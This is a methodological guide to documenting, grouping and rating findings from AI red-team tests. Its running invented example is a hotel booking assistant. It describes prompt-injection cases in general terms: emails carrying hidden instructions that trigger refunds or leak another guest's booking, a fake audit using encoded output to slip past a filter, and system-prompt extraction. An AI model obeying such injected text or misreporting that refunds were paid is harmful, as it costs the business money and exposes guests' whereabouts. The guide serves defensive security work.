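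The seventh procedure may have revealed part of the system prompt. The list of results describes this disclosure as "possible", but the executive summary presents it as something an attacker can do, so an executive who read only the summary would take it as certain. A model may invent a system prompt when a user asks for one, but the company owned the chatbot and could probably have settled the question in a few minutes by comparing the reply with the real text.

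The words "flaw" and "incident" need the same care. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. F-1 is therefore a flaw, and calling it an incident would make a customer think the hotel chain had already lost money.

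Weaknesses that cause no direct harm still belong in the report. For example, the Japan AI Safety Institute notes that a system that exposes its inner workings can help an attacker design a more effective attack. F-3, in which the assistant reveals its system prompt, is a weakness of this kind. If the prompt contains no passwords or other secrets, the testers should state that they demonstrated no harm and describe the help to an attacker as inferred.

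### Keeping the inference separate

Reports often use phrases such as "could lead to" to move from consequences the tester demonstrated to ones that are only possible. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies how this affects language models that rate bug bounty reports, in which outside researchers describe weaknesses to a company for a possible reward. One report described a way to overwrite files on a server and mentioned that an attacker could use it to install a malicious program. The agreed rating included no loss of confidential data, because the researcher had not exposed any. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high.

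Feng and colleagues then tried a form with separate fields for the capability the attacker gains, the effect observed in the test, the consequences the reporter claims, and the facts the report doesn't establish. One of their test reports described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the weakness 6.1 out of 10 from the original report, on the assumption that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed. It scored the weakness 4.2 from the structured version.

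This trial covered four reports, and both the wording and the structure of the form mattered. An earlier version of the form, which explicitly stated that the reporter claimed no takeover, produced a score of 2.4. The two published human ratings of the same weakness were 3.5 and 8.1, so people also disagree about how far to follow the consequences.

An entry can also mislead if it covers only what happened in the test. In the file-overwriting case, a smaller model based its score only on the harmless file that the researcher had created, so it underrated an attacker who might overwrite important ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that raters should score the capability an attacker has once the attack has worked. F-1 therefore first states that an attacker can order refunds on other people's bookings, and then reports the nine dummy payments, which on their own would show a loss of zero euros.

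### Seven successful attacks, three weaknesses

After the tests, the Japan AI Safety Institute grouped the seven procedures into three weaknesses.

| Weakness | Procedures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A request for harmful content under a research pretext; a fake audit that asked for encoded output; an order to ignore the required format | Medium |
| Poor filtering of confidential documents | Step-by-step questions about the stored documents; a search for confidentiality markings; a search for documents with unusual properties | Medium |
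| Possible disclosure of the system prompt | False information about which instructions applied | Low |

An executive who hears "seven findings" will expect seven problems and perhaps seven fixes. The three attacks on the document store all work because nothing stops a confidential document from entering it, and all three fail if the company keeps such documents out. Counting them separately makes the chatbot look worse than it is and rewards a team for writing variations on an attack that already works.

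Grouping too broadly can hide a weakness. The fake audit succeeded because encoded text could apparently get past the filter on the chatbot's output. But the fixes proposed for prompt injection all concern the input: separating the system prompt from the user's text, using a fixed template and filtering out suspicious instructions. An engineer could make all of these fixes and close the finding without changing the output filter.

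A practical rule is to put attacks in the same finding if one change would stop them all. The sample would then have four findings, with the output filter as the extra one. F-1 and F-2 would stay separate, even though both probably depend on the model following instructions in an email. Requiring staff to approve every refund would stop F-1, but the assistant could still disclose another guest's booking.

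The rule depends on a guess about the cause, so the grouping is provisional until the retest. Engineers should rerun every procedure in a finding, since a fix may stop some and miss others. Some attacks won't fit neatly into one finding. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Microsoft's experience, an attack may exploit several weaknesses and one weakness may need several fixes. Cross-references between findings show these connections.

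The team should also group attacks by the weakness they revealed, regardless of the risk scenario they came from. The step-by-step questions in the sample belonged to a scenario about contaminated documents, and the list of results links them to harmful and false output, but they revealed the problem with confidential documents. Grouping attacks by scenario would have put these questions under the wrong weakness.

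The summary can give both numbers, for example "three weaknesses, found with seven attack procedures". The report should give success counts separately for each procedure.

### Evidence for a system that varies

The evidence for F-1 should include a record of the whole attempt, from the fresh start to the judge's decision, so that an engineer can investigate the finding. For the booking assistant, this includes the email, everything else the model received with it, the reply, each request to the refund tool and the payment service's response. The reply alone can mislead, because the assistant may tell a guest that it has paid a refund when no payment was made.

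Each record also needs the versions and settings listed in the scope section, and exact times so that an auditor can match a reply to an entry in the payment log.

The records should cover failed attempts too. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025) recommends taking a screenshot when an attack succeeds. If an attack succeeded on the twentieth attempt, a team that kept only the screenshot could have no record of the nineteen failed attempts before it, or of how close they came to succeeding.

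### Storing harmful and personal material

SysReptor's *OffSec AI Red Teamer Exam Report* (2026), a template for a certification exam, requires candidates to document every step, command, script and output, along with the prompts they gave to AI tools. A competent reader should be able to repeat the attack by copying and pasting. Engineers and examiners need this detail, but in a report that circulates around a company, it would give a working attack to anyone who obtained a copy. The full material therefore belongs in a restricted appendix or evidence store.

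The main entry then contains a general description and a reference number. This should be enough for most readers, including those who rate the finding. None of the structured reports that Feng and colleagues tested contained attack code. When the stronger model changed its score, the reason was always something in one of the form's fields, such as who could reach the weak component, never the missing code. This evidence comes from only four reports.

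The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to protect the records under the organisation's confidentiality rules and keep them for a set period. For the booking assistant, the record store should have a short access list, a log of who opened what, and a deletion date after the last planned retest. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets an auditor confirm that nobody has altered a transcript.

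The booking assistant's transcripts contain only invented guests, so they are safe to keep. If a real guest's personal data appears in a test, the report should describe the type of data ("name, arrival date and room number of one guest") without reproducing it. The company's privacy officer can decide whether the original record must be kept.

Some material is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children, whether real or generated. A tester who saves a screenshot of it as evidence may commit an offence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this. Their own form starts with a question about such material, and people who answer yes are directed to the appropriate authorities instead of submitting a report. A red team should agree on an equivalent procedure with a lawyer before the first attack, especially if the application can produce images.

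### Microsoft's framework and the FLARE-AI form

Microsoft's red team describes each attack with a fixed set of parts, which it calls an ontology. The System is the model or application under test, and the Actor is the person the testers imitate. The attack consists of tactics (its broad stages), techniques (the methods) and a procedure (the exact steps). These exploit a Weakness and produce an Impact. The red team's job ends there, and the product team develops the mitigation.

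An example from Bullwinkel and colleagues closely resembles F-1. A scammer sends an email containing hidden instructions for an assistant that summarises a user's messages, and the assistant displays a malicious link. The weakness is that models often have trouble distinguishing the developer's instructions from the data they read. The impact depends on where the link leads.

FLARE-AI is an online form for anyone who finds a flaw in an AI system that is already in use. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing forms and schemes, which had between 7 and 53 fields, and consulting 49 experts. Long forms help the people who have to fix the flaw but discourage people from reporting it. FLARE-AI therefore has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all. Early in the form, the reporter answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it,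 and these answers determine which fields appear.

| Question | Microsoft's framework | FLARE-AI | What F-1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the testers attack? | System | Affected product or system | The component at fault |
| Who could do it? | Actor, hostile or harmless | Whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw | The access needed, and the preconditions |
| How? | Tactics, techniques, procedure | Category of tactic | The number of successes and attempts |
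| Why was it possible? | Weakness | Category of flaw | Which part of the cause the testers confirmed |
| What follows? | Impact | Categories of impact and harm; whether harm has already occurred | Consequences shown and inferred, in separate fields |
| Who fixes it? | The product team | The developers who receive the report | A named owner, and a status |

Microsoft's Actor is better than the "attacker" field in F-1 because it includes ordinary users who cause a failure by accident. A guest with a genuine complaint might also get a refund the hotel doesn't owe. If the testers had found such a case, the field should have read "any guest who complains".

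The framework has only one field for consequences, though. In one case study, Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech software to show how a criminal could automate phone scams. The Impact field reads "User falls victim to a scam", but the team built a proof of concept and describes no victim. The Weakness field reads "Insufficient LLM safety training". Microsoft can act on this when it trains the model itself, but a hotel chain that rents a model can't. A finding's cause should include something the owner can change, such as the missing check in the refund tool.

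Developers who receive reports told FLARE-AI's designers that they need to know the model, its exact version, how the person reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ. Of these details, most existing forms collect only the model's name. A red team covers most of them in the scope section, but an engineer may receive F-1 on its own as a ticket, so each entry should repeat the version or link to it.

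Sixteen fields may be too many for a minor finding. A team could follow FLARE-AI and require only a few, such as the identifier, title, component, evidence, count, consequence shown and owner, and fill in the rest for any finding that could delay the release.

### Letting software draft the findings

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes an automated attack tool that logs every prompt, response and automatic score, then turns these logs into findings. Each finding has a severity, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, the best attack prompt and the response to it, the attack method, labels from public lists such as OWASP's, and a link to the whole conversation. People can then change a finding's type (jailbreak, partial success, refusal or error), adjust its severity and record their reasons, and the tool recalculates the totals.

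The system's own test on Llama Scout shows why this review is necessary. The 674 attacks ended in 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, yet the software reported 573 findings. That is 152 more than the jailbreaks and partial successes combined. Exactly 152 findings also had low severity, so the software appears to have counted 152 refusals as findings. The published success rate is 85% (573 of 674), but counting only jailbreaks and partial successes would make it 62%.

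The software sets the severity using only the score and the attack category. It rates any nearly complete disclosure of a system prompt as critical, so F-3 would top the hotel chain's list, above the refunds. The Japanese sample, by contrast, rates the possible disclosure of a prompt as low. The software also produces separate findings for different attacks on the same goal, so somebody still has to group them.

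Other research suggests that automated drafts tend to err in the same direction. Feng and colleagues had eight models rate 240 bug bounty reports. With the best instructions, a model chose the right severity level for just under 50% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%. The models rated at least 45% of the reports too high whatever the instructions. When the instructions included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Most of these models are now old, and the newest ones have been tested only in the trial on four reports.

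*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 and two other models could tell valid bug reports from invalid ones, using 9,942 reports from the platform HackerOne. The models did well on the valid reports but often accepted invalid ones.

Software can safely fill in the parts of F-1 that come from the logs, such as the versions, times, counts and links to the evidence. A person should decide whether the result is a finding, which other attacks belong with it, what caused it and which consequences the test showed. Reviewers who start with the critical findings should also check a sample of the low ones, because the refusals in the Llama Scout test apparently ended up among them.

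## Rating severity and likelihood

Severity is how bad the consequence would be if someone exploited the weakness in real use. Likelihood is how probable that exploitation is over a stated period. The testers left F-1's rating blank because the owner fills it in for the final report.

A weakness can be severe even if nobody has exploited it. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak a company's internal data without any action by the user. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to the security company Field Effect. An executive deciding how fast to act needs both facts, and a single rating would not show them separately.

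### What each rating depends on

Severity depends on what the application can reach and who gets hurt. A hostile email that makes the booking assistant print a rude word does the hotel chain very little harm, while one that reaches the refund tool can cost the chain up to €200. Disclosing a guest's arrival date to a violent former partner is more severe, because it would harm her more than losing €200 would harm the chain.

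Likelihood depends on the attack success rate, how many people can reach the entry point, what skill they need, what they would gain, how often they can try and whether anyone would catch them. An attacker who sends one of the testers' refund emails ten times succeeds about 59% of the time. If two guests each do this within six months, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.41², or about 83%. If there is only a one-in-five chance that a single guest ever tries, the chance of a successful attack is about 12%. The success rate is the same in both cases, so the owner should also estimate how many people would try, for instance from past refund fraud.

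The severity and likelihood ratings must describe the same event. A rater who combines the severity of a hundred refunds with the likelihood of a single refund will overstate the danger. The simplest way to prevent this is to describe the event in one sentence before rating it.

### The Japanese levels

The Japan AI Safety Institute's sample final report defines three levels of impact on the system and three levels of attack feasibility. The institute presents these levels as an example, and companies may use their own.

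| Level | Impact | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| High | The whole system or an important function stops; confidential information leaks directly; many users are affected; the business can't easily continue | Needs no special technical knowledge or understanding of the system's internals; common tools and known methods are enough |
| Medium | One function stops for a time; some information leaks; performance drops markedly; a limited number of users are affected; work becomes less efficient | Needs basic technical knowledge, a custom tool, changes to an existing method and a basic understanding of the system |
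| Low | A minor fault or a temporary drop in performance; non-confidential information is exposed; staff can handle it in normal operation | Needs advanced expertise, a new method, detailed knowledge of the system, or special privileges or surroundings |

These levels are concrete enough for a rater to apply and an auditor to check. But the feasibility column only measures how hard an attack is. It omits motive, the number of possible attackers and the chance of detection, so a company that uses it as a likelihood rating will overrate easy attacks that nobody has a reason to make. The criteria also have no rule for an attack that fits two levels, such as one that needs no skill but requires an employee's account.

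### A demonstrated attack with low feasibility

All three prompt injection procedures that worked in the sample were requests typed into the chatbot in ordinary language. They appear to meet the written criteria for high feasibility, because the testers needed no special tools and all three are variations on known methods. Yet the sample rates feasibility as low for every risk it lists under this weakness.

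The report doesn't explain the rating directly, but gives several reasons why harm is unlikely. Only employees can use the chatbot, and staff, including a manager, check its answers before customers see them. The chatbot also doesn't pass its output to any other system.

The strongest argument for the rating is that only staff use the chatbot, so an outsider would need special access. But exploiting the weakness in the filtering of confidential documents requires the same access, and its feasibility is rated medium. Human review should reduce harm to customers, but it doesn't make the injection harder. It also wouldn't catch the sample's own example of damage, in which a server administrator puts the chatbot's output into an automated script and loses data.

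The sample report concludes that no measures are urgent because the team found no high-risk weakness. A high feasibility rating would move all the prompt injection risks from medium to high on the institute's grid, which would require the company to fix the current system.

Low may still be the right answer to a different question, namely how probable it is that a customer comes to harm. A better justification would rate that separately from the ease of the attack and record who could carry it out, whether anyone had tested the human review, and what would change the rating. An invented version might read:

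> We rate the ease of attack as high because any employee can do it by typing in the chat window. The likelihood of harm to a customer within six months is low because a colleague and a manager read every answer before it leaves the company. Our confidence in this rating is low because nobody has tested whether these reviewers would notice a manipulated answer. The likelihood of harm inside the company is medium because administrators sometimes copy commands from the chatbot. These ratings will need updating if customers gain access or another system starts using the output.

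### Four scoring schemes

A company that doesn't want to write its own levels can use a public scheme, but each of the main ones fits LLM applications badly in some way.

Under the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, the rater assigns sixteen scores from 0 to 9. The rater can enter them online in Beagle Security's *OWASP Risk Rating Calculator*. Four scores describe the attackers (skill, motive, opportunity and number), and four describe the weakness (how easy it is to discover and exploit, how well known it is, and whether anyone would detect an attack). The average of these eight is the likelihood. Another four cover technical losses, and the last four cover business damage. The rater uses the average of one of these two groups as the impact. A likelihood or impact below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

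This is the only scheme of the four that rates likelihood separately and covers motive and detection. But averaging can understate a severe impact. If an attack would bankrupt the company (9) without affecting its reputation, legal compliance or anyone's privacy (0 each), the average is 2.25, which counts as low. The skill score is also awkward because it rises with the attackers' expertise, so an attack that any guest could write in plain English gets a lower likelihood than one that only professionals would attempt, all else being equal.

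*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied the method to eight prompt injection attacks, using three language models as assessors. Two attacks scored medium, four high and two critical. The motive score was 7 or 8 for all eight, so it did little to distinguish them. It can be more useful in a red-team report, because the reward for hijacking an assistant depends on what that assistant can pay out or disclose.

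The **Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) v4.0** is the standard for rating conventional software flaws. FIRST, an international association of security incident teams, maintains it. A rater fills in eleven metrics on how an attacker gets in and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the affected systems lose. A formula turns these into a score from 0 to 10, with medium starting at 4.0, high at 7.0 and critical at 9.0. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues note that FIRST tells users not to treat the score as a measure of risk, and cite earlier research that found companies often do.

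CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works, such as 15% of the time, and it may score attacks carried out through text too low. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined add-on skills for AI agents and found average CVSS v4.0 scores of 3.57 for prompt injection and 1.84 for data exposure, both in the low range. A language model used as a judge still flagged the data exposure cases as suspicious, because instructions written in ordinary text could lead an agent to leak data. CVSS could plausibly miss this risk, but the disagreement doesn't prove whether CVSS or the language model is right.

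**AIVSS**, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, tries to correct CVSS for agents. The latest published version is 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS v4.0 score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = ( CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T ) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects how mature the attack is, with 0.50 for a theoretical weakness, 0.97 for a demonstrated one and 1.00 for one already in criminal use. M ranges from 1.00 for weak or no defences to 0.67 for strong, tested ones, though OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional.

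If a finding's CVSS score is low and the scheme's addition to it is large, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's powers instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. It also warns against averaging scores across findings or using decimals to rank findings within the same band.

However, AIVSS gives few low scores. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, seven are rated critical and three high, although four of the ten had low or medium CVSS scores. In one, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 under AIVSS. All ten examples assume weak or no defences, so a well-defended application would score lower. A company whose findings are nearly all high or critical will still need another way to decide which to fix first.

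Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems uses rules rather than a formula. Prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user clicking anything, and "important" if the attack needs at least one click. Revealing the system prompt does not count as a vulnerability. The rules are quick to apply, but Microsoft wrote them to sort reports about its own products, and they don't distinguish a €2 refund from a €2 million transfer.

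### F-1 under the schemes

Under the OWASP Risk Rating, reasonable attacker scores for F-1 are 3 for skill, 4 for motive, and 9 each for opportunity and number of possible attackers, since anyone can email the hotel chain. The weakness scores 7 for ease of discovery, 5 for ease of exploitation, 9 for public awareness of the technique and 8 for poor detection. These eight scores average 6.75, so the likelihood is high. The business damage scores are 3 for money, 5 for reputation, 2 for compliance and 0 for privacy. They average 2.5, so the impact is low. OWASP combines high likelihood and low impact into a medium risk.

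The AIVSS calculation starts with a CVSS v4.0 score of 6.9, because the attack works over the internet, needs no account or help from a user, and causes a limited loss of integrity. The assistant gets 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in natural language and behaving variably with weak safeguards. It gets 0.5 each for its limited tools, narrow context, partial logs and short-term memory, and 0 for the other three factors. These add up to an F of 5. With T at 0.97 and M at 1, the AIVSS score is 6.9 + 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 8.4.

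| Scheme | Result for F-1 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Risk Rating | Medium | Business damage averages out as low |
| CVSS v4.0 alone | 6.9, medium | Only a limited loss of integrity |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 8.4, high | The assistant acts alone and obeys text |
| Microsoft | Critical | The attack acts on another guest's booking without a click |

A supplier could pick any row and defend it. One judgement within a scheme can also change the result. If the rater considers the loss of integrity high because the attacker moves money, the CVSS score rises to 8.7 and the AIVSS score to 9.3, which is critical. Microsoft's result depends on whose booking the attacker uses. A dishonest guest who obtains a refund for his own stay isn't clearly acting on another user's behalf, even though this is the version of the attack that makes him money.

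CVSS also gives all three booking findings (F-1, F-2 and F-3) the same score, 6.9, if the rater treats each loss as limited. In AIVSS, the proposed fix of requiring staff approval sets the autonomy factor to 0, but this alone lowers F-1 only from 8.4 to 8.1, because every factor has the same weight. The score falls to 5.4 only if the rater also accepts staff approval as a strong, tested defence.

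The hotel chain would do better to write its own levels and base its decisions on them. If its ticketing software or a customer needs a CVSS or AIVSS score, the chain can add one, listing the scheme's version and all the inputs, but it shouldn't rank findings scored under different schemes in one list.

### Harms that security scores miss

An assistant can hurt people without leaking data or giving anyone unauthorized access. It may serve some guests worse than others, wrongly tell a guest with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, or promise a refund that the chain won't pay. CVSS has no metric for unequal treatment or false promises. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier criticism that version 3 ignored danger to human life, even in medical devices. Version 4.0 added optional safety values for predictable injury, which could cover the allergy advice, but a rater who fills in only the eleven base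 metrics will leave them out.

Microsoft handles harmful content separately. It lists categories such as hate speech, self-harm and fairness, and decides whether a report is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity. Its category for false information covers content created with intent to deceive, so an assistant's mistake about a cancellation deadline wouldn't fit.

The automated tool in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* rates these harms without considering where the output goes. When its attack led Llama Scout to write a software engineer job description in gendered language, the tool rated the finding high, as it does any bias finding with a compliance score of 0.9 or more. That rating may be right for a recruitment site that publishes the text automatically, but it seems excessive for a drafting tool whose output an editor always checks.

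A company can define levels for these harms by asking how badly a person could be hurt, how many people the failure affects, and whether the company can put it right afterwards. For the booking assistant, the result might look like this:

| Harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of money | Less than it costs to investigate | A larger loss with a fixed ceiling | Unapproved payments with no limit on their number |
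| Loss of privacy | Details of the application, but not of a person | A guest's details that don't reveal where the guest will be | A stranger learns where or when a named guest is staying |
| Unequal treatment | Clumsy wording, with the same service | Slower or poorer help for one group of guests | Refusal of a booking or refund because of a guest's origin, religion or disability |
| Dangerous advice | An error that can't cause injury | Advice that could cause a minor injury | Advice that could cause death or serious injury |
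| False promise | A misunderstanding that staff can correct in time | A guest loses money that the chain can repay | A guest loses something that money can't replace, or many guests rely on the same false promise |

These harms often need no attacker. In those cases motive and skill don't matter, and the owner should start from ordinary use when rating likelihood. If one reply in 1,000 gives the wrong cancellation deadline and the assistant answers 20,000 emails a month, about 20 guests a month will receive a false deadline. That likelihood is high, even though a security team might dismiss a failure rate of 0.1%.

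A single rude or unhelpful reply rarely proves unequal treatment, so testers have to send many pairs of emails that differ in only one detail, such as the guest's name, and compare the replies.

### How much raters disagree

Wunder and colleagues tested how consistently people use CVSS. In an online survey, they asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four of ten common software flaws. The participants disagreed particularly about three metrics: where an attack can come from, whether it needs a user's help, and whether it affects other components.

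Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Each person had rated several flaws, so the share of individual ratings that changed was probably lower.

The researchers found that disagreement had more to do with the scheme's metrics than with the raters' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% had never read. Training alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The study used CVSS 3.1. Version 4.0 has since replaced the metric for effects on other components, but it still has metrics for where the attack comes from and whether a user takes part. For F-1, a rater might wonder whether an assistant that opens an email counts as a user. It does not, because CVSS counts only human users.

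*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, found far more agreement. Eight independent raters from universities and industry practised on two examples, then filled in the CVSS v4.0 metrics and the ten AIVSS factors for each threat. The researchers calculated severity bands from these answers. The bands agreed between pairs of raters 92% of the time and matched the original assessor's band in 111 of 120 ratings.

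The practice examples and detailed rubric probably helped the raters agree. But the 92% figure is not corrected for chance, and raters agree on bands more easily when a formula puts most threats in the top two. Two raters can also disagree about several factors and still end up in the same band. The study shows that trained people can apply AIVSS consistently, but not that its bands match the real danger.

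Language models can't yet rate severity reliably. In the study of bug bounty reports by Feng and colleagues, a model assigned the right severity level only about half the time, even with the best instructions.

### Making the ratings more reliable

The owner should write an example for each level before rating anything. For the hotel chain, a high loss of privacy could be "a caller learns that a named guest arrives on Friday", and a low one could be "the assistant reveals the name of its email filter". Raters can then compare a new finding with a case they've already agreed on, which is easier than interpreting the word "serious".

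Two people should rate each finding without seeing each other's ratings. One should understand the attack, such as a tester who knows how little effort an injection takes, and the other should understand the business, such as a finance manager who knows whether anyone checks refunds. Neither should be responsible for the launch date. If their ratings differ, they should find the fact they disagree about and check it if they can, rather than average the ratings. If they can't settle it, the report should include both ratings, and the owner should plan for the higher one until there is better evidence.

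Each rating needs a sentence explaining the reason for it and what would change it. This lets the next team apply the same reasoning in six months and makes it harder for a manager to lower a rating quietly. The raters should also add a confidence level, separate from likelihood, that describes the quality of the evidence. A high likelihood with low confidence often means that a quick test, such as sending the hostile emails through the spam filter, should come before a laborious fix.

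### The ratings of the three booking findings

The hotel chain uses the severity levels above. It defines high likelihood as a chance above 50% within the six months before the results expire, medium as 10 to 50%, and low as less than 10%. These details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Finding | Attack success rate | Severity | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1: unapproved refund | 15% | High: each email can cost €200, and nothing limits the number of refunds | High: any guest could profit, tries are free and no alert appeared | Medium: nobody tested the spam filter or the finance department's checks |
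| F-2: disclosure of another guest's booking | 3% | High: both successes gave a stranger a named guest's arrival date | Medium: the attacker needs a particular target, but can keep trying | Low: there were only two successes |
| F-3: disclosure of the system prompt | 80% | Low: the prompt contains no passwords or personal data | High: curious users often ask for it, and most attempts work | High: the testers compared the replies with the real prompt |

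Ranked by attack success rate, F-3 comes first, followed by F-1 and F-2. Ranked by severity and likelihood, F-1 comes first, because neither of the others is rated higher on either. Most owners would also fix F-2 before F-3, even though F-3 succeeds 24 times as often, because revealing the prompt does no direct harm. That would change if a developer put a password in the prompt. F-3 also makes F-1 slightly more likely, because it would let an outsider read the prompt before writing a refund email, as the testers did.

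The two raters disagreed on only one finding, F-2. The finance manager rated its likelihood low because 58 of the 60 attempts failed. The tester rated it medium because someone looking for a former partner wouldn't stop at one email. At the observed success rate of 2 in 60, the chance of at least one success is about 29% in ten independent tries and 82% in fifty. The manager accepted medium after learning that the assistant doesn't block a sender after repeated failures, and the raters recorded that a limit of five emails a day from one address would be a reason to revisit the rating.

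## The heat-map: how it is built and what it hides

On a heat-map, or risk matrix, the owner puts each finding in the cell that matches its severity and likelihood, and the cell's colour determines how soon the company has to act. Many executives look at the heat-map but not the ratings behind it, so a mistake in its design can lead the company to fund the wrong fix.

### Building the map

The hotel chain could build its map in six steps.

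1. **Choose the levels.** Use the same levels as the raters. Three per axis is enough for a handful of findings, and five would require finer distinctions than most red-team evidence supports.
2. **Define the axes.** Print the range and the period next to each level, for example "Medium: 10 to 50% within six months". If an axis measures how easy the attack is, don't label it "likelihood".
3. **Set the colours and the actions.** Decide what each colour requires of the company before anyone rates a finding. A manager who already knows that a finding will land in a red cell has a reason to argue for making that cell yellow.
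4. **Place the findings by identifier.** A reader can look up "F-2" but not an anonymous dot.
5. **Mark the uncertainty.** If the evidence fits several cells, draw a bar across all of them.
6. **Show each position before and after the fix.** Use a hollow marker for the position the owner expects, and fill it in only after a retest.

Companies differ in how strictly they apply the colours. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* notes that organisations often state the decisions for red and green cells as clear-cut rules, but that the preferred practice is to treat them as decision aids. A reasonable compromise for a red-team report is to keep the rules and require a named executive to sign any exception.

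### The Japanese grid

The Japan AI Safety Institute gives each risk one to three points for its impact on the system and one to three for the feasibility of the attack, then adds the two scores.

| Impact | High feasibility (3) | Medium feasibility (2) | Low feasibility (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (3) | 6: high | 5: high | 4: medium |
| Medium (2) | 5: high | 4: medium | 3: medium |
| Low (1) | 4: medium | 3: medium | 2: low |

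If the result is high, the company has to fix the current system. If it is medium, the company can fix it now or wait for the next replacement. A low result requires no action in the current system. A company that adopts this grid should set a date for the "next replacement", because it could be years away.

The sample final report divides its three weaknesses into eight risks and rates each one in a table, without plotting them. On the grid, they would go here:

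| Weakness | Number of risks | Impact and feasibility | Score on the grid | Score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 | High and low | 4: medium | 4: medium |
| Prompt injection | 1 | Medium and low | 3: medium | 4: medium |
| Poor filtering of confidential documents | 2 | Medium and medium | 4: medium | 4: medium |
| Possible disclosure of the system prompt | 2 | Low and low | 2: low | 2: low |

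The score in the second row is wrong. The Japan AI Safety Institute rates the risk of harmful output reaching customers as medium impact and low feasibility, which adds up to 3, but the report prints 4 and repeats it in the table of improvements. Somebody probably copied the score from the three neighbouring risks. The required action stays the same because 3 and 4 are both medium, but a similar slip between 4 and 5 would change it. A spreadsheet formula would prevent such errors.

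### The booking assistant's findings on the grid

The hotel chain uses the same scores and colours but replaces feasibility with its own likelihood levels. It also adds a column for attacks the team considered dangerous but did not test.

| Severity | Low likelihood (under 10%) | Medium likelihood (10 to 50%) | High likelihood (over 50%) | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4, yellow: F-1 once staff approve refunds (expected) | 5, red: F-2 (may be low or high) | 6, red: F-1 | Card-number requests from a hijacked assistant; instructions planted by an employee |
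| Medium | 3, yellow: no finding | 4, yellow: no finding | 5, red: no finding | None rated |
| Low | 2, green: no finding | 3, yellow: no finding | 4, yellow: F-3 | None rated |

Without the last column, a reader would not see the card-number attack. An empty cell means only that the team has no finding with those ratings. Areas that nobody tested or rated, such as attacks in French and German, belong in a list under the map.

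F-2 needs a bar because its success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. One person who makes ten independent tries would then have a chance of between about 9% and 70% of succeeding at least once. That range covers all three likelihood levels, so the score could be 4, 5 or 6.

F-3, the disclosure of a system prompt that contains no secrets, scores 4 because it is so likely. A finding with high severity and low likelihood also scores 4. The finance manager first rated the likelihood of F-2, telling a stranger when a guest arrives, as low. If that rating had stood, F-2 and F-3 would have had the same score and colour, and would have looked equally urgent on the map.

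*Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* describes multiplying the points as a common way to sort cells into bands, but the two findings would still tie because 3 × 1 equals 1 × 3.

### How a smaller risk can end up in a red cell

The grid can also put two risks in the wrong order, which is worse than a tie because a tie leaves the order open. Suppose a company divides likelihood into bands at 10% and 50%, and losses at €10,000 and €100,000, then rates two risks, X and Y, using the Japanese scores.

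| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 49% | €99,000 | 2 + 2 = 4, yellow | €48,510 |
| Y | 11% | €101,000 | 2 + 3 = 5, red | €11,110 |

Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by loss. X has more than four times the expected loss of Y, yet the company has to fix Y now and may leave X until the next replacement. The grid rates both likelihoods as medium, although X's is 49% and Y's is 11%. Their losses differ only slightly but fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so that small difference determines the colour.

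Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such reversals are a general problem. They are most common when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more likely risks tend to be less severe, as with X and Y. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", because a company would do better to choose at random. Red-team findings may well follow this pattern. F-3, for example, is more likely than F-2 but far less severe.

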